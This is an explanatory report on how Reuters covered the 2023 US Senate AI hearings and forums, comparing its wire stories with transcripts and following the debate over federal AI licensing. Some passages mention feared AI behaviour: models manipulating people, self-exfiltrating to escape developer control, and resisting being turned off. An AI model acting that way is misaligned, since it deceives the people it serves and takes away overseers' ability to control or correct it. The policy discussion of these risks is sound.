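# Reuters coverage of the 2023 US Senate AI hearings and Schumer's AI Insight Forums

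## What was Congress debating about AI in 2023, and how did Reuters cover it?

In 2023 the United States Senate debated how to regulate artificial intelligence in public committee hearings and in nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" that the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held between September and December. Reuters, an international news agency that sells its reports to other outlets, covered both. Newspapers, broadcasters and trade magazines in many countries carried its stories, so a reader in South Africa or Malaysia may well have read about the debate in Reuters' words.

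The debate began with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. By April 2023 it had more than 100 million monthly users. In *US Senate leader Schumer calls for AI rules as ChatGPT surges*, Reuters reporter David Shepardson called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Legislators worried about misinformation, scams, discrimination and, as the year went on, biological weapons.

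Many of them also thought they had made this mistake before. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that held the best-known hearings. At a September hearing, he called social media an "unmitigated disaster" and said Congress had "outsourced" the problem to large corporations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened the May 16 hearing with remarks on "what happens when technology outpaces regulation", according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*.

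Any AI bill needed support from both parties, because Democrats narrowly held the Senate and Republicans narrowly held the House. A presidential election was due in November 2024, and in the spring of 2023 a fight over the federal debt ceiling took up much of Congress's time. By October 20, the law firm Covington had counted nearly three dozen hearings on AI that year and more than 30 bills. Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) found no consensus on what a comprehensive law should contain or on the procedure for writing one.

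The procedural disagreement was over whether to use hearings or forums. In a hearing, a committee's senators question witnesses in public and for the record, and the same committee can later amend a bill and vote on it. Axios (2023) reported in June that Schumer thought hearings were too slow and the wrong format for AI, though committee chairs would still have to propose the bills. The forums were meant to teach senators about the technology before they regulated it. Schumer acknowledged that bipartisan agreement was still a long way off, according to Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023). Hawley and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren attacked the first forum for its lack of transparency, and the Republican Marsha Blackburn complained that Congress had always done its business "in the sunshine", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus'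 on AI legislation*.

Reporters can hear every answer at a hearing, and anyone can check their stories against a transcript afterwards, but during a forum they have to wait outside and rely on what participants choose to tell them.

Reuters' main stories on Congress and AI ran as follows. For the last date the account is from Axios.

- April 13: Shepardson reports that Schumer has circulated a framework for AI rules.
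- May 15: Bartz and Dastin (2023), in *Washington is determined to govern AI, but how?*, survey the options before Congress.
- May 16: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies. The South African paper Business Day runs the story as Reuters' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman calls for rules to guard against AI abuses* (2023). The Canadian broadcaster Global News credits the reporting to Bartz, Siddiqui and Dastin.
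- June 21: Schumer calls for "comprehensive legislation" and announces the forums, in a Reuters story that the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2023) reprints.
- July 25: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tells a Judiciary subcommittee that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons, in Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).
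- August 28: Cowan and Singh (2023), in *US Senate's Schumer to host Musk, Zuckerberg, other tech leaders*, give the guest list for the first forum.
- September 13: The first forum meets. Euronews carries one story as Reuters' *Elon Musk calls for AI 'referee' as tech moguls gather* (2023). In another, Reuters' *US Senate's Schumer* (2023), Schumer says that rules are necessary but should not come "too fast".
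- December 6: The series ends with sessions on "doomsday scenarios" and national security, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

### How a wire story is written, updated and reprinted

A wire story is a news agency's report, which client outlets reprint whole or in part, and it often has several versions. Refinitiv's *Real-time News User Guide* (2020), written for buyers of the Reuters feed, describes the usual sequence for breaking news. Reuters first sends an alert, a single line in capitals with the essential fact. A newsbreak follows within five to 20 minutes, with a headline and perhaps two to four paragraphs. Some 20 to 30 minutes later, Reuters may send an update of six to 20 paragraphs. Each further update normally replaces the last, but the alert and the newsbreak stay on clients' screens.

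Replacing a story on the Reuters wire with a fuller version does not update copies already on newspaper websites. An outlet that published the early version may keep showing it, with the same date and byline as the fuller one.

For example, Shepardson's shorter story on Schumer's April announcement, which the Illinois radio station WMBD posted on its site, reported that Schumer wanted bipartisan agreement on a "new regulatory regime" but included almost nothing about what the regime would do. The updated version explained that companies would have to let independent experts test AI systems before release and give users access to the findings. It also noted that Schumer had not yet drafted legislation and that the plan would need the approval of Congress and the White House.

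Whichever version of a story an outlet takes, the opening paragraphs reach the most readers. In the April 2008 edition of its *Handbook of Journalism*, Reuters tells reporters to use the "inverted pyramid", which puts the elements of a story in declining order of importance, so that the story makes sense "no matter where the reader stops or the sub-editor makes the cut". Reuters' own desks cut overlong copy from the bottom up. According to the handbook, people at trading screens often stop after the first paragraph, a newspaper may keep only a couple of paragraphs for a news-in-brief column, and an online service will put just the first two on its main page.

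This is based on editors' experience, not a count of readers. The handbook was also 15 years old by 2023, and some of its rules had evidently lapsed. For example, it limits headlines to 50 characters, and the second headline on the May 15 overview has 60. But the 2023 stories still clearly follow the order of importance.

Headlines vary more than the text because outlets can write their own, as Business Day and Euronews did. Others publish the feed unchanged, such as India's ThePrint, which carried the April story and tells readers that the page is "auto generated from the Reuters news service" and that it takes no responsibility for the content.

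### The May 15 overview

Diane Bartz and Jeffrey Dastin published their overview the day before Altman's testimony. It is the most useful of the year's stories for understanding the debate because it sets out the competing proposals and who favoured them.

Reuters first ran the article as "Washington is determined to govern AI, but how?" Before the hearing, it sent out an updated version titled *AI in Washington's crosshairs but consensus far from certain*. The body hardly changed, apart from a new sentence saying that the debate would be in focus on Tuesday, when Altman was to make his first appearance before a Senate panel. The first headline presents the will to regulate as settled and leaves only the method open. The second takes its doubt from the opening paragraph of both versions, which includes the words "consensus is far from certain". It is the better summary, since the article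 ends with a Republican aide who is wary of the whole effort. Insurance Journal's reprint, *Washington Is Determined to Govern AI, but How?*, kept the first headline and lacks the paragraph that explains whom Reuters had interviewed.

That paragraph lists a US senator, congressional staffers, AI companies and interest groups. The senator is Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat. The companies are OpenAI, represented by its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and Anthropic, represented by its co-founder Jack Clark. Clark said that congressional staff were keen to act early on AI, partly because they felt they had been too late with social media. The two named interest groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, both represent business. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, said that the industry's main priority was to resist "premature overreaction". Bartz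 and Dastin quoted no academics or civil rights groups. The only Republican in the piece is an unnamed aide, and Reuters ranks anonymous sources as the weakest kind in its own handbook.

The overview presents two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the legal duty should fall on the developer that builds an AI system or the company that uses it to deal with the public. The second is whether the rules should depend on the danger of a particular use or the power of the technology itself.

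IBM and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted risk-based regulation, under which rules apply to particular uses of AI according to their danger, rather than to the technology itself. IBM calls its version "precision regulation". In an example Bartz and Dastin gave, the Food and Drug Administration, which already regulates medical devices, would scrutinise an AI system that diagnoses cancer, while nobody would regulate AI for entertainment. The European Union was moving toward similar rules. Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber proposed that "risk be determined by impact to individuals", and thought that a video recommendation might matter less than a decision about someone's health or finances.

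The appeal to business is fairly clear. The maker of a general-purpose model might have no obligations to the government until a hospital or bank used the model in a sensitive field, and even then the regulator could be an agency that the hospital or bank already dealt with.

Bennet thought this was insufficient. The senator had introduced a bill to create a government task force on AI and wanted a "values-based approach" that prioritized privacy, civil liberties and rights. One of Bennet's aides said risk-based rules might be too rigid and miss dangers such as AI that recommends videos promoting white supremacy.

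Crenshaw and Bennet's office both used video recommendations as an example, Crenshaw as a typical harmless case and Bennet's office as one the rules would miss. The office's objection is strong against any fixed list of dangerous uses, because a recommendation system does its harm across millions of small choices, none of which looks like a medical decision. It is weaker against Crenshaw's general test, since a regulator could find that recommendations seriously affect individuals and move them up the scale. But someone would have to notice the harm first, which had taken years with social media.

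Crenshaw speaks in the sixth of the first version's 23 paragraphs, and the Bennet aide's reply comes in the sixteenth. A newspaper that cut the bottom half of the story, which the form makes easy, would have printed the Chamber's example without the reply.

The proposal furthest from IBM's came from an OpenAI researcher, who had suggested a federal agency to license the training of powerful models. Murati cared less about the mechanics than about agreement on the standards and the risks they were meant to reduce. Bartz and Dastin added, without comment, that the last major new regulator was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2007-2008 financial crisis.

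The Republican aide told Reuters that AI proposals should not become "the mechanism for government micromanagement of computer code like search engines and algorithms". Reuters used the phrase as a heading halfway through the article, but put the quotation itself in the final paragraph, which an editor short of space would cut first.

### How well the overview forecast the dispute

Bartz and Dastin were right on the main point. Covington found no consensus in October. In December, after the forums ended, Axios (2023) judged that it was not much closer to knowing how Congress would handle AI than six months earlier. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026, and Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) described new momentum but no roadmap to a law. That May, weeks after Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials, Axios' *AI executive action stalled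 by infighting* (2026) reported that there was still no new federal AI regulation.

It was also a safe forecast, because a polarised Congress with an election coming is unlikely to create a regulator in any field, and nearly every sentence about the future was hedged.

Reuters was less reliable on where the resistance would come from. Its overview said that "some Republicans may balk at any AI regulation," and party did come to matter. In 2026, a reporter for the Washington news site NOTUS tried to document the views of every member of Congress on AI and found them strikingly partisan. But none of the Republicans interviewed opposed all regulation. Hawley had joined Blumenthal in proposing a licensing framework within four months of the overview. In the summer of 2025, the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a proposal from House Republicans to block most state and local AI rules for ten years.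 The overview did not discuss whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI.

The choice between developers and users also proved less strict than it had seemed in May. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that licensing laws should cover both, according to IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*.

The licensing proposal advanced fastest. Bartz and Dastin mentioned a standalone regulator near the top of their article but left the details of a licence to the nineteenth paragraph, well below the risk-based approach. Two days later, *Washington Confronts a New AI Fight* (2023), published online by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, described an agency to license the most powerful AI platforms as the most concrete idea to emerge from Tuesday's hearing. Senators of both parties and Altman had supported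 it, but disagreements were already emerging.

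## What did Reuters report from the May 16 hearing, and what did it leave out?

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the May 16 hearing as the first in a series on rules for AI. It ran from 10 a.m. to 12:54 p.m. and drew thirteen senators, four of them from outside the subcommittee, according to the official print, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and chair of its AI ethics board; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies but was best known as a critic of systems like ChatGPT.

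Blumenthal opened with a recording about technology outpacing regulation. Software trained on his Senate speeches had cloned his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin.

Hawley wondered whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He did not think anyone in the room knew. A few minutes later, Altman said AI could be "a printing press moment".

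Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". He summed up the witnesses' message as "stop me before I innovate again". Montgomery replied that IBM's business depended on public trust in the technology and that the company had been asking for such rules for years.

The hearing stayed friendly. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman what rules he would write and then whether he would be qualified to administer them. Altman replied that he loved his current job. Toward the end, Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they favour rules and then object to every specific one, but he thought these witnesses meant it.

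### How the story moved from licences to elections

Reuters published a story before the hearing because its reporters had seen Altman's prepared remarks. In *OpenAI chief goes before US Congress to propose licenses for building AI*, Bartz and Dastin wrote that he planned to ask the government to consider requiring licences for companies that develop powerful AI. China Daily's Hong Kong site stamped its copy 12:04 on May 16, which was about ten hours before the hearing if that is local time. The site's headline, Reuters' *OpenAI chief wants US Congress to propose licenses for AI* (2023), reversed the roles, since Altman was proposing licences to Congress.

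Bartz and Dastin's preview was out of date within hours, so newspapers that printed it later had to change the verbs. India's Business Standard did so consistently, writing that Altman "was set to tell" Congress about licences. South Africa's Cape Times, on the digital newsstand Zinio, changed the first sentence to "told Congress yesterday" but kept "is set to advocate" licensing in the next. It also printed "Regulation of AI is essential" simply as something Altman said, although Reuters had attributed the line to his prepared remarks, as the copy in Pakistan's The Express Tribune shows. Altman never spoke the line at the hearing. The closest he came was to say that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical".

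Once Altman was testifying, Reuters rewrote the story around elections. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, carried an early version as Reuters' *OpenAI chief concerned that AI might compromise elections* (2023). It is timestamped 22:10 Indian time, or 12:40 p.m. in Washington, so it was apparently online fourteen minutes before Blumenthal closed the hearing. Altman is the only witness it mentions, and it names no senators. But it keeps a useful paragraph from the preview explaining that licences could let the government hold companies to safety standards, for instance by having them test systems before release and publish the results.

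The fullest version is *OpenAI chief concerned about AI being used to compromise elections* (Bartz, Siddiqui and Dastin, 2023). It added two senators and Montgomery but dropped the paragraph on the purpose of licences. The online broker XM reprinted it with Reuters' own notes still attached, including "Adds quotes from Hirono, paragraphs 5-6". Malaysia's The Star published the opening of the same Reuters text under the same headline, at a web address that still contains the old headline about licences.

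Reuters had good reasons for the new lead. Altman's spoken answers were news, while Reuters had already reported his prepared testimony, and a presidential election was eighteen months away. Hawley, Coons, Hirono and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, all asked about elections. But the change moved licensing down to the seventh of 14 paragraphs, though senators of both parties had raised it repeatedly that morning.

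### What Altman was nervous about

The first two paragraphs of the story come from a single answer to Hawley. He had brought a paper by researchers at MIT and Google, "Large Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion". The researchers adapted a language model to the media a particular group consumes, and the model could then predict how that group would answer survey questions. Hawley asked what would happen when companies, campaigns or foreign governments used such predictions to work out how to influence voters.

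Altman said he worried more broadly about the general ability of models to manipulate and persuade, and to provide "interactive disinformation" to one person at a time. With an election coming the next year, he called this "a significant area of concern" and said he was "nervous about it". He thought that some regulation would be "quite wise", that people should know when they are talking to an AI, and that companies would need rules on what to disclose about such models.

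Bartz and colleagues condensed this fairly, but they reported Altman's nervousness and left out his next sentence, in which he said that people adapt quickly. He said Photoshop had fooled many people until they learned that a picture might be altered, and that AI would be "like that, but on steroids". The story also narrowed a concern about persuasion in general to one about elections.

The story quotes Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, as saying, "There's no way to put this genie in the bottle." The quotation is accurate to within a word, but Booker was starting to ask Marcus how Congress should go about creating an agency. Reuters left out Marcus's reply that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles".

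The fifth and sixth paragraphs cover Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, who had seen a fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested and asked whether it counted as harmful. Altman did not answer directly. He said it would be "a great policy" to require labels on generated images, and Reuters reported this accurately. Reuters left out the exchange that followed, in which Hirono pointed out that Congress could require labels without an entire licensing scheme. Altman agreed and explained that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, not current ones. Without that exchange, a reader who goes straight from the Trump picture to the paragraph on licensing could easily take licences as a remedy for fake pictures.

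Klobuchar gave the morning's most concrete election example. Her staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place, a Lutheran church in Bloomington, Minnesota. The tweet directed voters to "1234 Elm Street", a made-up address. Altman replied that OpenAI could detect someone generating such tweets in large numbers, even if a single one got through. Reuters left out this exchange, although it would have suited the story's lead better than the genie remark.

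### Two mistakes about licensing and data

The eighth paragraph concerns which AI systems should need a licence. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, had asked Altman which capabilities should make a model subject to the rules. Altman wanted to send a considered answer later, but Ossoff pressed him to "opine". According to Bartz and colleagues, Altman's example of a "great threshold" was the ability to manipulate people or change what they believe.

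In the Senate Judiciary Committee's print, Altman called persuasion and manipulation "a good threshold". He then said that a model that could help create "novel biological agents" would be "a great threshold". Hendrix's rush transcript, published the same day, matches the print on both adjectives. Reuters applied "great" to persuasion and manipulation and left out the biological example. The error is small, but a reader would conclude that manipulation was Altman's best candidate for a licensing threshold and would not learn that he had mentioned biology. Ten weeks later, biological attack was the main subject of Reuters' story on Dario Amodei's testimony.

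The ninth paragraph makes a worse error. It reports Altman as saying that companies should have the right to keep their data out of AI training, but in both transcripts he was talking about users. He told Ossoff that users should be able to opt out of having their data used by "companies like ours or the social media companies", and that their data should be easy to delete. A reporter typing quickly may have caught the word "companies" and attached the right to them. Altman later told Blumenthal that OpenAI does not train on data that business customers submit through its API, which lets other firms build on its models. But he was describing OpenAI's practice, not proposing a right.

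The same paragraph adds that, according to Altman, "material on the public web would be fair game". These are the reporters' words, and he did not go that far. Ossoff had asked how an opt-out could work when developers gather so much text from the open web. Altman answered that he had meant an opt-out for the questions and other material that people type into ChatGPT. He said that models could "certainly link out" to public web pages even if OpenAI did not train on them, and that there should be more ways to have personal data taken down. He left open whether developers should be free to train on the rest.

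Altman had been about as careful with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, who raised training data earlier and more sharply. She had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks and got what she called a different version of "Simple Man". She asked Altman to commit to not training on artists' copyrighted work without their consent. He did not commit. He said that creators deserve control over how their work is used, and that Jukebox, the OpenAI music system she was worried about, was a research release and not a product. Reuters left out this exchange, which was probably the most informative one of the hearing about OpenAI's position on training data.

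Still, the wire story has considerable merit. It covers nearly three hours in about 420 words, while the full hearing fills 56 printed pages. The official print came out only in 2024. Transcribers working from a recording also make mistakes. In Hendrix's version, Booker says that Google backs "Philanthropic" instead of Anthropic, and Hendrix warned readers to check quotations against the video. The official print has an error too, with Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, telling Montgomery that "AI is not you", where Hendrix has the obviously correct "new".

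Every phrase Reuters quoted matches what the speaker said, give or take a word. The mistakes are in the paraphrases, which are harder to check and which other outlets copied unchanged. The rush to publish is enough to explain the errors on the day, but a usable transcript was available by that evening, and XM's copy still contains them.

### The missing witness and the missing disagreement

Neither the Deccan Herald's version nor XM's mentions Marcus. He was the only witness who did not speak for a company selling AI, and much of the day's criticism of those companies came from him. He warned that AI systems would produce "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before". He wanted a safety review involving independent scientists before any system reached 100 million people. He also said, with Altman sitting beside him, that OpenAI had set out to benefit humanity without the pressure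 to make money, but seven years later was "largely beholden to Microsoft". Reuters mentions Microsoft only in a neutral sentence about who backs OpenAI.

By leaving out Marcus, Reuters may also have missed the best-known line of the hearing. Blumenthal had quoted an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal gave him another chance to answer, Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite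 wrong".

Even then, Altman did not say how. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press (AP), a competitor of Reuters, wrote that Altman "mostly avoided specifics". O'Brien connected the answer to a later one, in which Altman told Kennedy that models could be tested for dangerous capabilities, such as whether they can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape their developer's control. The version by Bartz and colleagues mentions such fears only in a background sentence, which says some critics warn that AI could end humanity. It leaves out that the head of OpenAI was asked about this under oath.

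The AP also gave the proposed agency more prominence than Reuters did, and was closer to what Altman said. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023), which ran the AP's text, put "a U.S. or global agency" in its headline. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT's Chief Testifies Before Congress, Calls for New Agency* has the proposal in its third paragraph. When Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman's first was to "form a new agency" that would license the most capable systems and could take a licence away. In its fullest version, Reuters reports only that he "suggested" the US should consider licensing and testing requirements. Five paragraphs later it mentions a licensing agency, but attributes the idea to an unnamed OpenAI staffer, whose recent proposal Reuters had already reported.

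In the last paragraph of its story, Reuters wrote that Montgomery urged Congress to concentrate on the areas with the greatest potential for harm, which is IBM's "precision regulation" in brief. But when Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the US needed a new agency for AI, she said, "I don't think so." She later agreed with Booker that she could imagine the need for one. Reuters did not report that the three witnesses had, for a while, clearly disagreed. It had described the same dispute between IBM and OpenAI in its overview the day before, so it is odd that the reporters left out the exchange in which a senator brought it into the open.

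Close to a third of the Reuters story is background that did not depend on the hearing, such as the race to bring AI to market and the White House's meeting with technology executives. Some of this helps readers who are new to the subject or missed the previous day's story, but it takes up more space than a proper exchange between Montgomery and the two senators would have needed. The story doesn't mention jobs, though O'Brien reported Blumenthal's concern about them. It also omits Altman's statement to Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

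### "I wouldn't say never"

Near the end of its story, Reuters accurately reported Altman's answer about advertising in a single sentence, which has held up well. Booker had asked whether OpenAI would ever show advertisements. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's print, Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never." He explained that there might be people OpenAI wanted to serve and "no other model that works", but said he really liked charging for subscriptions.

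OpenAI now sells advertising on a large scale. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT advertisements had reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. By early December the figure was $3 billion, according to OpenAI's chief financial officer in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure projects recent sales over a full year and followed a Cyber Monday spike, so it may not last. The rate was $2 billion before the holiday period.

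This does not contradict what Altman told Booker. OpenAI says the purpose of the advertisements is to help pay for a free version of ChatGPT, which is close to the exception he described. His earlier answer to Hawley looks more dated. Hawley had asked about AI systems that learn exactly what holds each person's attention, and Altman said this was a fair worry about other companies. He said OpenAI had no advertising business, so it was not building profiles of its users or trying to get them to use ChatGPT more. He added that it would even "love it if they'd use it less", because it was short of chips. Marcus answered that highly targeted advertising was "definitely going to come", and that he did not know what Microsoft had in mind.

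## How would a federal AI licence have worked, and what became of the idea?

Under a federal AI licence, a company would need the government's permission to develop or release certain systems, and the government could take that permission away. Nearly everyone who discussed licensing with senators in 2023 had different answers about which systems should need a licence, when a company should have to apply, what it should have to prove and who could stop it.

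Cullen O'Keefe, a research scientist at OpenAI, wanted the government to step in at the earliest stage. In an April talk at Stanford University, he proposed an Office for AI Safety and Infrastructure Security, or OASIS. According to Reuters, companies would need a licence from it before training powerful models or operating the data centres that make such training possible. The office could not test a model before it was trained, so it would presumably have to judge a company's plans, its security and the amount of computing power involved.

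Reuters described OASIS in two sentences of its May 15 overview. They cover who would need a licence and when, but not what counts as a powerful model or whether the office could withdraw a licence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, told Reuters that a trustworthy body could "hold developers accountable" to safety standards.

### What the May witnesses proposed

Altman set out his own plan the next day, when Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. According to Hendrix's transcript, Altman first proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He then called for safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release. Finally, he proposed independent audits by outside experts to check whether the model meets the standards, so that the public would not have to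 rely on the company or the agency.

Ossoff asked which models should need a licence. Altman said the easiest method was a compute threshold, under which the rules would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. His examples of such capabilities were manipulation and helping to create biological agents, the two that Reuters mixed up. Under either threshold, he wanted to exempt small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects, whose developers publish their models for anyone to use.

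Altman had suggested licensing both the development and the release of powerful models. A capability threshold works reasonably well for release, but the senators did not pursue the difficulty of applying one to development. A developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, so the agency would have to predict its capabilities beforehand. The obvious basis for that prediction is computing power, which the developer knows roughly before training starts.

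Marcus wanted a review before a system reached 100 million people. The developer would have to make a safety case, as a drug company does for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showing that the benefits outweighed the harms. Qualified outsiders would check the reasoning. Releases to a million or even ten million people could go ahead, since problems might come to light while the damage was still limited. After release, a "nimble monitoring agency" would keep watch and could recall a product.

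Counting users is easier than measuring capabilities, but it misses dangerous systems that few people use. Because of cybersecurity risks, Marcus also wanted outside review of tools like AutoGPT, open-source software that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code.

He thought this work needed a cabinet-level organisation. He told Durbin that existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could deal with parts of the problem, but that there were too many risks and too much to keep up with for each agency to work separately. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's print of the hearing, he also suggested an international agency, which Altman supported.

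Montgomery opposed all of this at first. IBM wanted Congress to define the highest-risk uses of AI and require companies to assess how their systems affected the public in those uses. She told Coons that regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new agency could slow action on present harms. Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed.

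She gave some ground under questioning, though she still wanted the rules to follow how the technology was used. When Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she said, "some of them potentially, yes." She was just as guarded when she conceded to Booker that she could imagine the need for a new agency. When he tried to get her to endorse work on one, she encouraged Congress to make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate "the uses of the technology" and to understand emerging risks, before adding, "So, yes."

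### Fake pictures, capture and expertise

Hirono pointed out that fake images can be labelled without a licensing scheme. This answers a weak argument for licences, but not the stronger one about more powerful future systems. She was just as doubtful about IBM's alternative, which was to base rules on how AI is used. She told Montgomery that a person can ask the same AI tool for a joke or for help with election fraud, and she did not see how such rules could separate the two.

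A licence risked protecting the companies already in the market. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of an agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. He feared something like "greenwashing", with rules that achieved little except to keep out small firms that could not afford to comply. Altman had just said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. A high threshold for requiring a licence would help spare smaller firms, at least until they grew large enough to reach it.

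It would do nothing about the other kind of capture, in which the regulator comes to share the industry's views. Kennedy asked Altman whether there were people qualified to run the new agency, and Altman offered to send recommendations. He was probably trying to be helpful, but OpenAI would have been recommending the people who would decide on its licences.

Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. He proposed instead that Congress give anyone harmed by AI a right to sue the developer, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that this would make a lot of lawyers wealthy, that cases could take a decade or more, and that existing law had gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley asked if Marcus really thought the courts would be slower than Congress. "In some ways," Marcus said. Hawley answered that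 the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, worried about regulators' competence. He warned the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". For every success in government regulation, he said, you could think of five failures. None of the witnesses had a real answer. His objection concerned budgets and salaries as much as the design of a licence, and it also applies to the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, so it hardly favours Montgomery's plan.

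### Bennet's agency for digital platforms

The first agency bill after the hearing came from Bennet, not the subcommittee. On May 18, he reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, with Welch as co-sponsor. According to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023), the idea had gained momentum from Altman's testimony two days earlier, and the new version addressed AI more explicitly than the 2022 original. It also required age checks and a design code to protect children.

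Bennet's commission would have regulated a different group of companies from Altman's. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senator Bennet proposes federal commission to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a body with power over the algorithms of "systemically important digital platforms", which the commission would designate. Platforms would qualify because of their importance, regardless of the capabilities of the models behind them. That would suit Bennet's concern about recommended videos well, but a laboratory could train a very dangerous model without running a platform.

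In late April, Reuters' *U.S. senator introduces bill targeting AI's shortfalls* (2023) had covered a milder Bennet bill to create a task force that would review US policy on AI and find ways to reduce threats to privacy and civil liberties. Reuters' May 15 overview mentioned this bill but not the older proposal for an agency, so a reader could easily think that Bennet wanted only a study.

The agency bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and went no further, according to Congress Docket's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023). Six days after the first forum, Bennet (2023) wrote to Schumer that the moment "requires a new federal agency". In January 2024, Graham, a Republican, joined Bennet, Welch and Warren in another letter to Schumer. Graham and Warren had introduced their own bill for a commission on online platforms, according to the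 Office of Senator Bennet's *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency* (2024).

### From the July hearing to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

By the subcommittee's next AI hearing, on July 25, Blumenthal had decided that he wanted a new agency. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* quotes him telling the witnesses that the country needed "some kind of regulatory agency, but not just a reactive body". He wanted it to invest in research on countermeasures, for example against an AI system that resisted being turned off. This partly answers his own warning in May, since an agency with its own researchers would be harder to outmanoeuvre.

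The witnesses were Amodei and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Reuters led with biological weapons and reported Amodei's evidence with some care. He said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could already fill in some steps of weapons production that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks". He did not think AI could yet help build a whole weapon and called this a "medium-term" risk.

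But the version in Malaysia's The Star does not mention Bengio, Russell, licences or an agency. It quotes Blumenthal saying that the hearing's purpose was "to write laws", but does not report what he wanted the laws to do. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) also led with the danger, but did report that Amodei urged Congress to legislate.

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework on September 8. It is an outline for a future bill, and the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal has five parts:

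1. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents.
2. The oversight body and private individuals could take AI companies to court over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for what users post, does not cover AI.
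3. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
4. Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers access to data. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, and providers would watermark deepfakes or mark them by other technical means.
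5. Companies using AI in high-risk decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could ask for a human review. Strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

The first part combines two competing ideas from May. General-purpose models would need a licence because of their power, as OpenAI wanted, and facial recognition would need one because of its use, which is closer to IBM's approach. The second part is Hawley's proposal to let people sue. He had evidently decided that an agency was tolerable if the courts could act as well. The framework would also impose "strong conflict of interest rules" on the agency's staff to guard against regulatory capture.

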